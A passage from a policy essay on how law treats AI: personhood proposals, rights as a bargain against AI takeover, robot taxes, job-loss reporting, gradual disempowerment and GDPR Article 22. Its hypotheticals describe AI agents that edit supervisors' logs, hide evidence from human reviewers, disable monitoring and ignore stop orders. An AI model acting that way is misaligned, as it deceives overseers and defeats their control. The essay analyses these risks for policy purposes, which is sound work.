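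Chesterman describes a version in which the founder makes the AI a member before leaving, but calls the reading of the law this requires "somewhat tortured". Many statutes dissolve a company that has had no members for a certain time. A founder might try to get round this by having two companies own each other, but a judge could well treat that as an abuse. Real attempts to put software in charge have also fallen short of the theory. In 2014 a Hong Kong venture capital firm announced that it had appointed a program called Vital to its board, but its managing partner later conceded that the firm only treated Vital as a member with observer status.

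In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki accepted Bayern's argument and found it frightening. LoPucki expected companies with no human controllers to do best in crime and terrorism, where they would have the greatest advantage over companies run by people. A corporate identity would let the software running such a company trade and accumulate wealth while concealing that it was software. American governments often do not know who controls the companies they register, and if one government tightened its rules, a company could move elsewhere.

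LoPucki's point about registration is strong even if Bayern misreads the statutes. A company with a human member on paper could follow a program's decisions just as closely, and an ordinary company register would not show whether anyone could overrule the program.

### Rights as a reason to cooperate

Salib and Goldstein (2026) take the opposite approach to personhood in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They assume that companies may succeed in building AI systems that have human-level abilities and can carry out long-term plans, and that these systems will be misaligned by default. People and AI systems would then have conflicting goals, and Salib and Goldstein ask what could keep that conflict from becoming violent.

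Their answer starts from a problem in existing law, under which an AI system cannot own anything or go to court if somebody breaks a promise to it. Humans and the AI therefore cannot safely rely on a deal with each other, and each has reason to fear that the other will strike first. The table shows this as a game, with the humans' payoff listed first and the AI's second. The numbers are illustrative, and only their ranking matters.

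| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Humans attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The humans do better by attacking whether the AI keeps the peace (4 against 3) or attacks (1 against 0). The same is true for the AI, so both attack and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both kept the peace. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In Salib and Goldstein's version, attacking means destroying the other side or permanently disempowering it.

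They propose to change the payoffs by giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongs done to them. *Beyond Control*, a summary of the argument on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of an AI that trades a cure for cancer for computing power, which it uses to pursue its own goals. Both sides gain, and they can trade again. If years of trade raise the value of peace from 3 to 6 for each side, while attacking a peaceful partner still yields only 4, a side that expects the other to keep the peace now does better by keeping it too.

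According to the 2024 version of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a right against needless harm, like the one some animals have, would do little for safety. It might make an AI's life better, but it would not give humans and AIs anything to trade. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, the two scholars point out that companies and nation-states, which are also powerful and not human, already have the rights they propose.

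*Beyond Control* concludes that cooperation becomes the dominant strategy for everyone, the best choice whatever the other side does. That is too strong for a simple game like this one, because an AI that expects an attack still does better by attacking, scoring 1 instead of 0. With peace worth 6, keeping the peace is the better choice only for a side that puts the chance of an attack below two thirds. Rights would therefore make peace possible but not certain, and much would depend on trust. The small, repeated deals that Salib and Goldstein favour are a reasonable way to build that trust.

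The argument also assumes that AI systems respond to incentives. The coin-collecting agent that went to the old spot out of habit would not have changed course for the sake of future trade. A more capable system might not care about the future either, if its goals concern only its current task, or it might cooperate while weak and attack once strong. But a system that cannot plan ahead is also less likely to organise a takeover, so the assumption is most plausible for the systems that would be most dangerous.

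Courts would have to enforce judgments against AI systems. The proposal answers part of the objection by Bryson and her co-authors, since a court could seize an AI's property. It would be harder to find the defendant if the system had copies on servers in several countries, and harder still to decide which copy had made the contract. Courts would also have to enforce judgments in favor of AI systems. An AI would have little reason to keep the peace if it expected its developer to take its money or the next legislature to repeal its rights. No court could enforce anything after a successful takeover, so the argument relies on the trade that the AI would lose to deter one.

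The most doubtful assumption is that rights would not add too much to an AI's power. In the cancer example, an AI with goals that humans do not share ends up with more computing power. As it grows richer, an attack becomes more likely to succeed and worth more, and if the value of a successful attack passes 6 in the game above, the dilemma returns. Trade benefits even a party that is better at everything, because each side can specialise, but this does not guarantee that trading with people will always be worth more to an AI than taking their land and power stations.

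It is also unclear whether developers could still shut down an AI that had legal rights. If they could do so at will, property and the promise of future trade would be worth little to the AI. If the law forbade this, people would have given up one of the powers whose loss defines loss of control. The proposal makes more sense as a plan for living with systems that people can no longer control than as a way to keep control of them. It takes the risk more seriously than the European Parliament did in 2017, but people would give up more than they gained by adopting it while they can still shut AI systems down.

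### States that rule personhood out

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, report that the law classifies AI systems as objects wherever the question has been decided. They expect this to cause growing confusion as systems behave more like persons, and would consider treating some advanced systems as persons. Several American states have instead banned AI personhood by statute.

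Idaho denied legal personhood to AI in 2022, in a single sentence that also covers environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. Utah followed in 2024 with House Bill 249, which forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, bodies of water, plants, weather and astronomical objects, among other things. AI was probably not the Utah bill's main concern, since campaigners had wanted legal rights for the shrinking Great Salt Lake and much of the public argument over the bill was about the lake. Neither statute mentions loss of control or requires anyone to supervise an AI system.

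Ohio's House Bill 469, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in 2025, is more ambitious. As introduced, it would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying, owning property or managing companies. It would make owners and users responsible for harm, and developers too if a defect caused it. It would also require owners to maintain oversight and control of any system that could affect human welfare, property or public safety. The bill enforces this duty through negligence, so a court would normally consider it only after somebody had been harmed. The bill lapses unless both chambers pass it before the legislative session ends in December 2026.

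The bans largely meet the objection that firms could shift their liability to a robot. They also let the owners of AI systems keep their ownership and the legal right to switch the systems off. They are less effective against Bayern's company, because the legal person is the company, not the software. Ohio's ban on AI managers comes closer to preventing this arrangement, but a human manager who always followed the program's advice would seem to satisfy it.

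The bans are a more direct obstacle to Salib and Goldstein's proposal, which depends on AI systems believing that people will honour the systems' rights. A state that has forbidden its officials to recognise those rights cannot easily promise to honour them. Legislators who think such systems are a long way off, or who would never bargain with one, will not see this as a drawback.

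## Robot taxes and job losses

Legislators who would never treat a machine as a person have often been willing to treat it as a worker. They ask how many people will lose their jobs, what will happen to wages, and who will pay the taxes those people used to pay. Officials can answer these questions with payroll records and tax returns, so they find this framing fairly easy to apply, but those records don't show whether a machine does what its owner wants.

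### The automation commission of the 1960s

In the early 1960s, many Americans feared that computer-controlled machines would put millions of people out of work. In *Confronting Automation*, the historian Andrew Meade McGee describes an "automation panic" in which machines seemed able to replace even managers. The Senate's Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower discussed a national commission on the subject in July 1964, and Congress created one that August.

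The commission's 14 members included the union leader Walter Reuther, the economist Robert Solow and Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM. Watson dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because IBM sold them. Congress told the commission to identify which workers technology would displace over the next ten years, and in which industries and places. Congress also wanted to know the effects on communities, families and "human values", a phrase broad enough to cover almost any concern.

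The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress focused on employment in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966). It measured output per hour, unemployment and years of schooling, and projected the number of jobs in each occupation to 1975. Its recommendations were reasonable responses to people losing their wages: an income floor for families, a computerised system for matching people to jobs, and public employment for those who could find no other work.

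In an introduction to the report, the chairman, Howard Bowen, listed the fears that technology had aroused. He mentioned nuclear annihilation, pollution, damage to people's personalities and unemployment, but not machines that act against their users' wishes. Norbert Wiener had already warned, in a 1960 essay in *Science* called "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", that a machine might pursue a badly chosen purpose too quickly for anyone to intervene.

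The omission is understandable, since the computers of 1966 kept accounts and ran machine tools, and anybody could unplug them. The commission also measured the problem by unemployment, which does not show how well people control their machines, and the issue lost urgency as unemployment fell. The rate dropped from 5.0 per cent in August 1964 to 3.8 per cent by the time the members reported, according to the blog Conversable Economist (2014). Bowen insisted that the basic issues were as pressing as before, but a public that had worried about unemployment had less reason to listen.

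### Europe's robot tax and two White House reports

Fifty years later, the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee raised the idea of a robot tax in the same report that included the idea of electronic personality. The committee reasoned that robots might take over much human work without creating enough new jobs, leaving pension and welfare systems short of contributions. In recital K, it therefore suggested examining a tax on the work a robot performs, or a fee for using and maintaining one, to fund support and retraining for the unemployed. It also asked the Commission to monitor which fields were gaining and losing jobs, and called for a debate on tax and welfare that would include a general basic income.

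Mady Delvaux's draft of May 2016 had considered collecting more data. It raised the possibility of corporate reporting requirements, as Digital Watch's *Draft report of the European Parliament proposes ‘civil law rules’ for robots* noted at the time. Companies would have had to disclose how many smart robots they used, how much they saved in social security contributions by using robots instead of people, and how much of their revenue came from robotics and AI. The authorities would have learned much about each robot's effect on public finances, but not how often people had tried and failed to stop it. The committee left this requirement out of its final list of what the legislation should contain.

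In February 2017 the full European Parliament rejected the robot tax along with the basic income. A robot tax has practical problems, whatever one thinks of its aims. It discourages investment that may make everyone richer, and legislators have to decide which machines to tax. An industrial arm that replaces a welder is an easy case. Software such as a spreadsheet is harder to classify, though it has probably replaced more clerks than any robot has.

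The committee came closer to the question of control in recital L, where it warned that robotics might concentrate "wealth and influence in the hands of a minority". It recognised that people who lose their work may also lose power. But it was worried about power passing to a small group of people, who would presumably still control the robots.

In late 2016, the Obama administration considered jobs and control in separate reports. In October, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) described a scenario in which super-intelligent machines escape human control and, at worst, humans go extinct. The council expected general AI, which would at least match a person across all cognitive tasks, to be decades away. It concluded that long-term concerns about such systems "should have little impact on current policy".

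The council argued that the government should do almost the same things whether or not the fears were justified: deal with existing problems of safety, security and privacy, and fund research on longer-term ones. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from a research institute that had long warned about uncontrollable AI, called the result "very promising". The argument works for cheap measures that are useful anyway, such as safety research, but less well for expensive ones. A government would consider restricting the development of the most capable systems, for example, only if it took the risk seriously.

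The October report also had a section on safety and control, which drew on a workshop where experts had said that nobody should deploy a system without good reason to think it could be controlled. One example was a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so switches off its own vision. The council recommended that professionals develop AI safety engineering into a mature field and that officials monitor progress towards general AI. It left the economic questions to a separate White House working group.

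The Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (December 2016) cited estimates that automation threatened between 9 and 47 per cent of American jobs. The lower estimate came from looking at the separate tasks within each job, and the higher one from classifying whole occupations. On the higher estimate, 83 per cent of jobs paying under $20 an hour would come under pressure, compared with 4 per cent of those paying over $40.

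The president's economic advisers also estimated how many jobs self-driving vehicles could threaten, by multiplying the number of people in each driving occupation by the share of those jobs they thought were at risk. For heavy trucks, the share was 80 to 100 per cent of 1,678,280 drivers, or about 1.3 to 1.7 million jobs. For school buses it was only 30 to 40 per cent, because the driver also looks after the children. The total across all driving occupations was 2.2 to 3.1 million jobs. Because the share depended on what else the driver did, the estimate would have been the same whether the trucks always stopped when ordered to or sometimes did not.

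In a list of jobs that AI could create, the advisers considered that AI might stray from its purpose. They wrote that machines that learn may need supervision to ensure that AI "does not diverge from originally intended uses". They therefore treated misalignment as a source of jobs for supervisors.

In a box headed "The End of Work?", officials went further and considered whether machines might eventually operate with so little human help that society would need a way of allocating resources other than paying people for their labour. They called this speculative. They asked how people would get an income, but did not discuss whether people whose work nobody needed would still have much say in how the economy ran.

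Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* quotes an interview in which Barack Obama gave a plausible political reason for the emphasis on jobs. He said most people were worrying about whether a machine would take their job, not about the singularity, the point at which machines rapidly surpass human intelligence.

### The job-loss bills of 2025 and 2026

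Congress returned to the subject in 2025. *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, a brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, counts six bills on AI's effects on the labour market between March 2025 and March 2026. The most relevant here is the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced on 5 November 2025.

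The bill would require major companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter. According to Fox News, they would have to state how many people they had laid off or hired because of AI, and how many positions they had left open because a machine now did the tasks. The department would publish the totals. Sen. Mark Warner argued for the bill on the grounds that good policy "starts with good data" (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost*, 2025).

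None of these data would describe how the AI behaved. Suppose an insurer in Ohio and another in Texas each replace a claims handler earning $60,000 with an AI agent. The Ohio agent follows its instructions, but the Texas agent has learned to close difficult claims without reading them, and it edits the log its supervisor checks. Each insurer reports one layoff and saves the same salary. The government loses about $9,200 a year in payroll taxes from each, and a robot tax designed to recover that money would charge them equally. If the Texas insurer discovered the problem and rehired its claims handler, its next report would show one job gained.

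This limitation matters only if legislators assume that by tracking jobs they are also tracking AI. It would be unfair to call it a defect in a labour statistic, since nobody expects the unemployment rate to detect fraud. Other laws could require the Texas insurer to supervise its agent.

The U.S. Senate referred the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), a job-reporting bill, to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list of selected bills, showed only the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent, as enacted by 3 August 2026. Proposals to tax automation have made less progress. Senator Bernie Sanders's staff on the same committee recommended a robot tax on large corporations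 in October 2025, but such a recommendation has no legal force unless Congress passes it as a bill.

### When replacing workers is itself the danger

There is a good argument that job losses matter for control after all. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they cannot function without them. The mechanism has five steps:

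1. Work gives people both money and bargaining power. About 60 per cent of American national output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending is around 70 per cent of it. Companies therefore need people as customers and as staff, and staff can strike or leave.
2. AI becomes cheaper and better than people at most tasks. Companies that insist on human workers, or on close human oversight, lose business to companies that don't. People also stop training for work they expect machines to take, so skills start to disappear before the machines are ready.
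3. Governments come to rely on taxing AI profits instead of wages. They also need fewer human officials, police and soldiers, who can at present refuse an order.
4. Governments then have less reason to educate their citizens, consult them or avoid provoking them. Elections may continue, but politicians depend on AI systems to draft laws, interpret them and carry them out.
5. Each change makes the others harder to reverse. For example, companies that profit from automation can spend the proceeds on lobbying against limits to it.

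The paper's main real-world comparison is with "rentier states", which are funded by oil or similar revenue. Their rulers depend less on taxing citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that society can drift away from human interests even while each AI system does what its users specified. If they are right, the obedient agent in Ohio contributes to the danger about as much as the deceptive one in Texas, and a count of lost jobs still measures something important, even though it ignores how the systems behave.

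This is gradual loss of control on the scale of a whole country. It does not fit the European code's definition well, because that definition is about control of "a model". People might still be able to switch off any particular system, but they could not switch off all of them without also shutting down their food supply, hospitals and government.

Kulveit and colleagues support progressive taxes on AI revenue, but mostly as a stopgap, because companies would try to avoid them and countries without them might grow faster. They worry more that people who live on state payments would lose some of the leverage that workers have as taxpayers and would depend on the state's goodwill. The basic income that the European Parliament rejected could therefore have protected people from poverty and still left them with less power.

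*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws on a similar scenario but reaches a different conclusion about redistribution. In its pathway, people lose their jobs to AI and eventually cannot afford to meet their basic needs. The paper therefore treats meeting those needs as part of managing the risk, which would make a basic income a safety measure.

### Objections and replies

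History gives an obvious reason for doubt. Americans feared mass unemployment in 1964, and within two years unemployment had fallen. Kulveit and colleagues reply, following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, that earlier machines automated narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex work, which AI may also be able to do. This is fair, but it assumes that AI will outperform people in new jobs as well as existing ones. The paper includes a simplified model in which wages rise at first, then collapse shortly before full automation. If that happens, healthy employment figures would give little warning.

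Norway is a harder case for the theory, because it has great oil wealth and is still one of the world's most democratic countries. Pensioners are also a problem for the theory, since in most rich countries they do little paid work and politicians still court them. A defender can answer that Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and that both Norway and its pensioners still depend on a large human workforce. No modern state has ever been able to do without one, so neither example settles what would happen if a state could. But both suggest that votes and established institutions matter more than the theory implies, at least for a generation or two.

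People might also keep their influence by owning the machines. A country could give every citizen shares in AI companies, for instance, so that profits replaced wages. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which owned most of the country's wealth before the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocrats stayed rich, and the people who overtook them were human, so the example is less frightening than it sounds. But it does show that owning assets is not enough to keep power when somebody else decides how to use them.

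*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and colleagues and of a similar theory by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, points out that such scenarios assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people steadily lose power. But advanced AI depends on chip factories, power grids, investors and paying customers. A society in which most people had lost their incomes might have trouble maintaining these, and angry voters might deliberately interrupt progress. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that AI systems would by then be running the factories and buying from one another, and that better surveillance would make protest less effective. Both are possible, but only if AI takes over production and policing before the backlash, and Kulveit and colleagues give no strong reason to expect that order.

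The early steps of the mechanism are the most convincing. Companies face pressure to automate, and they stop training people for work that machines can do. The later steps, in which democratic governments stop serving their citizens and humanity permanently loses control, are much more speculative. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet know where the tipping points are or how to measure how far the process has gone.

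### Whether labour legislation has taken up the argument

No labour bill appears to have linked job losses to loss of human control, although several documents come close. Congress told the 1960s commission to study effects on "social structure" as well as employment, but its main recommendations concerned jobs, income and public services. White House staff imagined an economy that hardly needed human labour and asked how people would be paid. Hawley said that the 2025 bill would help ensure that AI "works for the people, not the other way around". That phrase would also fit the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*, but he was explaining why the government should count layoffs. A witness at some hearing may well have linked job losses to loss of control, but the argument has not visibly influenced what legislators propose to measure.

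A reporting bill could easily include it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how much money those systems spend without supervision. A simpler addition would be to have each employer state in its quarterly report whether it still has anyone who can do the automated work or overrule the system that does it. The two insurers might well answer differently from a third that had kept a few experienced claims handlers, even if all three had laid off the same number of people.

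## Data protection law and the right not to be judged by a machine alone

None of the American job-loss bills would make an employer say whether anyone can still overrule its software. European data protection law has long required something similar, but only to protect people whom a computer assesses. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions that a machine makes alone. The officials who worked on its predecessor in the early 1990s worried more broadly that people would defer to computers until their own judgment no longer counted. That worry is close to gradual loss of control, but the rule they wrote covers only a small part of it.

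### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

In March 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed a French government project, SAFARI, to link official files on citizens through a single identity number. The outcry led to the data law of 6 January 1978. Article 2 barred courts from basing a decision that assessed human behaviour on an automated profile of someone's personality, and barred public bodies and companies from basing such a decision solely on one. Article 3 let people learn and contest the reasoning behind automated results used against them.

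The European Commission took up the idea in its 1990 proposal for a data protection directive. According to the explanatory memorandum, people had an interest in taking part in decisions that mattered to them, and could not do so if institutions judged them by their "data shadow" alone.

In the memorandum to the amended proposal of 1992, officials warned that human decision-makers may give too much weight to the output of increasingly sophisticated software, because it has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and so abdicate their responsibility. One of their examples was an employer who rejects a job applicant solely because of a computerised psychological test. Psychologists later named this tendency automation bias.

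Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive did not match the concern behind it, which was that people would give computers too much weight. It restricted only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and someone who relies too heavily on a computer is still taking part in the decision. The European Parliament tried to widen the rule in 2014, during the negotiations on the GDPR, and failed.

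| Text | How much automation brought the rule into play | What the person could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| French law, 1978 | Any reliance on a profile by a court, sole reliance by anyone else | The information and reasoning used |
| Directive, 1995 | Sole reliance | The logic involved and, in some cases, a chance to give their view |
| Commission proposal, 2012 | Sole reliance | Human intervention, as one possible safeguard |
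| Parliament's position, 2014 | Sole or predominant reliance | A human assessment and an explanation of the result |
| GDPR, 2016 | Sole reliance | Human intervention, a chance to give their view and to contest the decision |

The Commission's 2012 memorandum has about two sentences on the article. They cite the old directive and a Council of Europe recommendation on profiling, but do not repeat the warning about people surrendering their judgment. By then the Commission had titled the article "Measures based on profiling", and the main concern was what companies could infer about people. Negotiators removed the word "predominantly" in the final negotiations. The explanation remained only in recital 71.

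### The elements of Article 22

In the leading case on Article 22, a German bank refused a loan to an applicant, whom the court papers call OQ, after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had worked out OQ's credit score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that only the bank had made a decision. If that was right, OQ had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank could not explain the score behind its decision.

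In its *SCHUFA* judgment of 7 December 2023 (C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union treated Article 22 as having three conditions that must all be met.

There must be a decision. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a credit score, if whoever receives the score "draws strongly" on it in choosing whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

The right applies only to decisions that rest solely on automated processing, as SCHUFA's scoring plainly did. Cases are harder when a person approves whatever the computer recommends. In guidelines from 2017, revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities advised that human involvement counts only if it is meaningful, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard in April 2023, in a case about drivers whose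 accounts Uber had deactivated after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

The decision must also have legal effects on a person, such as the loss of a welfare benefit, or affect the person to a similar degree. Recital 71 gives the refusal of an online credit application as an example. In OQ's case, the German court had reported that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time.

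When all three conditions are met, the decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. The court called this a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody complains. In the contract and consent cases, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

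*SCHUFA* made nominal human review a less useful defence, because a credit agency can no longer point to a bank clerk who nearly always follows its score. But the court did not define "strongly", and a lender that departs from the score in one case out of five could reasonably argue that it does not rely on the score strongly enough for the ruling to apply.

The right to human intervention also offers modest protection against gradual loss of control. Under the authorities' guidelines, a bank whose staff had forgotten how to set credit limits would be breaking the law, at least where the limits seriously affect customers, because nobody there could reconsider a case. A robot tax or a count of layoffs would not require the bank to keep staff who can do this work. But a bank with millions of customers could probably meet the duty with a few trained people and an appeals form.

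### A right to an explanation

Scholars argued for years about whether people could demand an explanation of an automated decision as well as a human reviewer. In *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) said that the GDPR would effectively create a right to an explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*. They pointed out that explanations of particular decisions appeared only in a recital, and argued that the binding articles gave people a right to no more than a general account of how a system works.

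The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Selbst and Powles (2017) argued in reply, in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights. For example, people can't easily contest a refusal without knowing what caused it.

The Court of Justice largely took this side in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the GDPR's rules on access to personal data gave the customer a genuine right to an explanation. The credit agency had to describe intelligibly the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data, and could not simply hand over a complex formula. It might be enough to say how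 far different data would have changed the result, for example that the customer would have passed with an income €200 a month higher.

The judgment establishes that the right exists and covers individual results, but leaves open how much a company can withhold. If a company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests case by case. The judgment also barely addresses companies that do not understand their own systems, a problem that was minor with credit scores but is large with neural networks.

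Explanations of this kind could occasionally expose misalignment. If researchers had asked the coin-collecting agent's developers what the agent would do if the coin were moved, the answer would have shown that it was not looking for the coin. But someone has to think of the right variation to ask about. A rejected customer will ask about income and address, and has no reason to ask whether the software behaves differently when it detects an audit.

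### Whether the reviewer can overrule the system

Article 22 assumes that a person who joins the process can correct it, but the evidence for that is mixed, and some of it is bad.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had people monitor a simulated flight with or without a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed problems it failed to flag and followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Expertise reduces this bias but does not eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced group was right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

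Other studies are more encouraging. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) examined a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had caused the county's software to show some wrong risk scores. Staff did not know about the fault, yet they were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, and found no sign that people followed an algorithm more readily than a human expert. This is only partly reassuring, because people can defer too much to both.

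Unlike many reviewers, the hotline staff did not depend on the score to understand the case, because they had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records. Reviewers also need enough time. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of an algorithm, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account, but if the figures are right, it is hard to see how the doctors could have been checking anything.

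In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect, and that the policies make faulty software seem legitimate. He would require agencies to produce evidence that oversight works before they rely on it. This seems right, and it need not be expensive. A bank could mix some files with known errors in with the real ones and count how many its reviewers catch. Article 22 does not require such a test, though the EU's later AI Act at least mentions automation bias in its rules on human oversight.

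All of these studies concern software that makes mistakes without trying to hide them. A system that misled its reviewer would be a harder problem, and Article 22 is badly suited to it. Suppose an insurer's AI agent recommends rejecting a claim and writes the summary that a human reads before signing, but leaves out a medical report that supports the claim. The reviewer is competent, has the authority to say no, spends 20 minutes on the file and agrees with the agent. Because the deception worked, an ordinary reading would find that a human took a meaningful part in the decision and that Article 22 does not apply.

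The claimant's lawyer could point out that the authorities' guidelines say a reviewer should consider all the relevant data, which this reviewer did not. *SCHUFA* might also allow a court to treat the agent's recommendation as the real decision, and the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and its use to be fair. But each of these arguments depends on someone discovering the missing report. The claimant's right to contest the decision makes that more likely, since the claimant knows the report exists, but it does not help when the system conceals something that only the insurer could have found.

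### Acts that decide nothing about anyone

Article 22 also leaves out AI actions that are not decisions about a person, and better reviewers could not fill that gap. Suppose a bank runs two AI agents. The first refuses a mortgage application without any human involvement. The second maintains the bank's servers, and it turns off a monitoring program that slows its work, then ignores an engineer's instruction to stop. Article 22 applies to the first agent, which anybody at the bank could switch off, but not to the second, because turning off a monitor is not a decision about an identifiable person.

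Other parts of the GDPR might apply to the second agent. If the servers hold customers' personal data, the bank has to keep that data secure, and it may have had to assess the risks before giving an agent access. It may also have to report a data breach. These duties could usefully prompt a bank to restrict what its agents can do, but they apply only when personal data is involved. If the agent ran on a machine that held only weather records, its refusal to stop would be just as worrying, but the GDPR would not apply.

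Gradual loss of control can also fall outside Article 22, because an agent that orders stock, chooses suppliers and schedules repairs may never significantly affect any one person.

### ChatGPT in Italy, and guidance on agents

The boldest use of data protection law against a general-purpose AI system began with a bug in ChatGPT that caused a data breach on 20 March 2023. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry in response to press reports of the breach, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). Ten days after the breach, it temporarily banned the developer, OpenAI, from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked Italian users. The Garante let the service return about a month later, after OpenAI agreed to make its privacy policy more visible and to give Europeans a form for refusing the use of their data in training, according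 to the IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*.

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025), a law firm's summary, called the decision one of the most significant actions against the company. OpenAI challenged it in court, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision.

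The judge's reason was jurisdictional. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that operates across the EU answers mainly to the authority in the country where it has its main establishment. On 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings, the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as that establishment. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations OpenAI had completed before then. The judge held that the Garante should have passed the case to Ireland because it had not yet reached a final decision.

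The ruling did not overturn the substance of the Garante's decision. The court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR, as the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga point out in an analysis that appears in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) said that the ruling did overturn the substance, but it was written the day after the ruling, before the court's reasons were public.

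The Garante alleged that OpenAI had failed to report the breach to it, trained models without first identifying a legal basis, provided an inadequate privacy policy, had no system for checking users' ages, and failed to run an earlier information campaign. None of these allegations concerned Article 22 or whether OpenAI could reliably direct its model. The Garante was enforcing a data protection law and had no mandate to look into matters outside it.

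The 2023 ban is more relevant to loss of control than the fine, because a regulator got a widely used AI service taken offline across a country within days, well before the EU had an AI Act. The Garante (2026) used a similar power in early 2025 to limit the processing of Italian users' data by the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek. Few of the measures legislators had proposed for robots would have worked as quickly.

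But the power covers the use of people's data in one country, and the model keeps running elsewhere. It also works only if the company obeys and can stop its system, which would be in doubt in a real loss of control. After the Rome judgment, a national authority that is not the lead one would usually have to rely on the GDPR's urgency procedure, which allows temporary measures to protect people's rights. That might be fast enough, but the authority would still need a threat to people in its own country.

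Later guidance has mostly kept to the same questions. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, issued an opinion on when an AI model counts as anonymous and when a developer's legitimate interests can justify training on personal data. The Board expressly left automated decisions out of the opinion.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office published a report on AI agents in January 2026, and Spain's data protection authority followed with guidance in February. Both treat an agent as a way of processing data, for which the organisation using it remains responsible. The British regulator warned that organisations may give agents overly broad purposes and access to more data than they need, and that agents could greatly increase the number of automated decisions. Limiting an agent's access helps keep the agent under control as well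 as protect privacy. If an agent does something its user never intended, the guidance at least ensures that a known organisation has to answer for it, but only where personal data are involved.

### The proposal to amend Article 22

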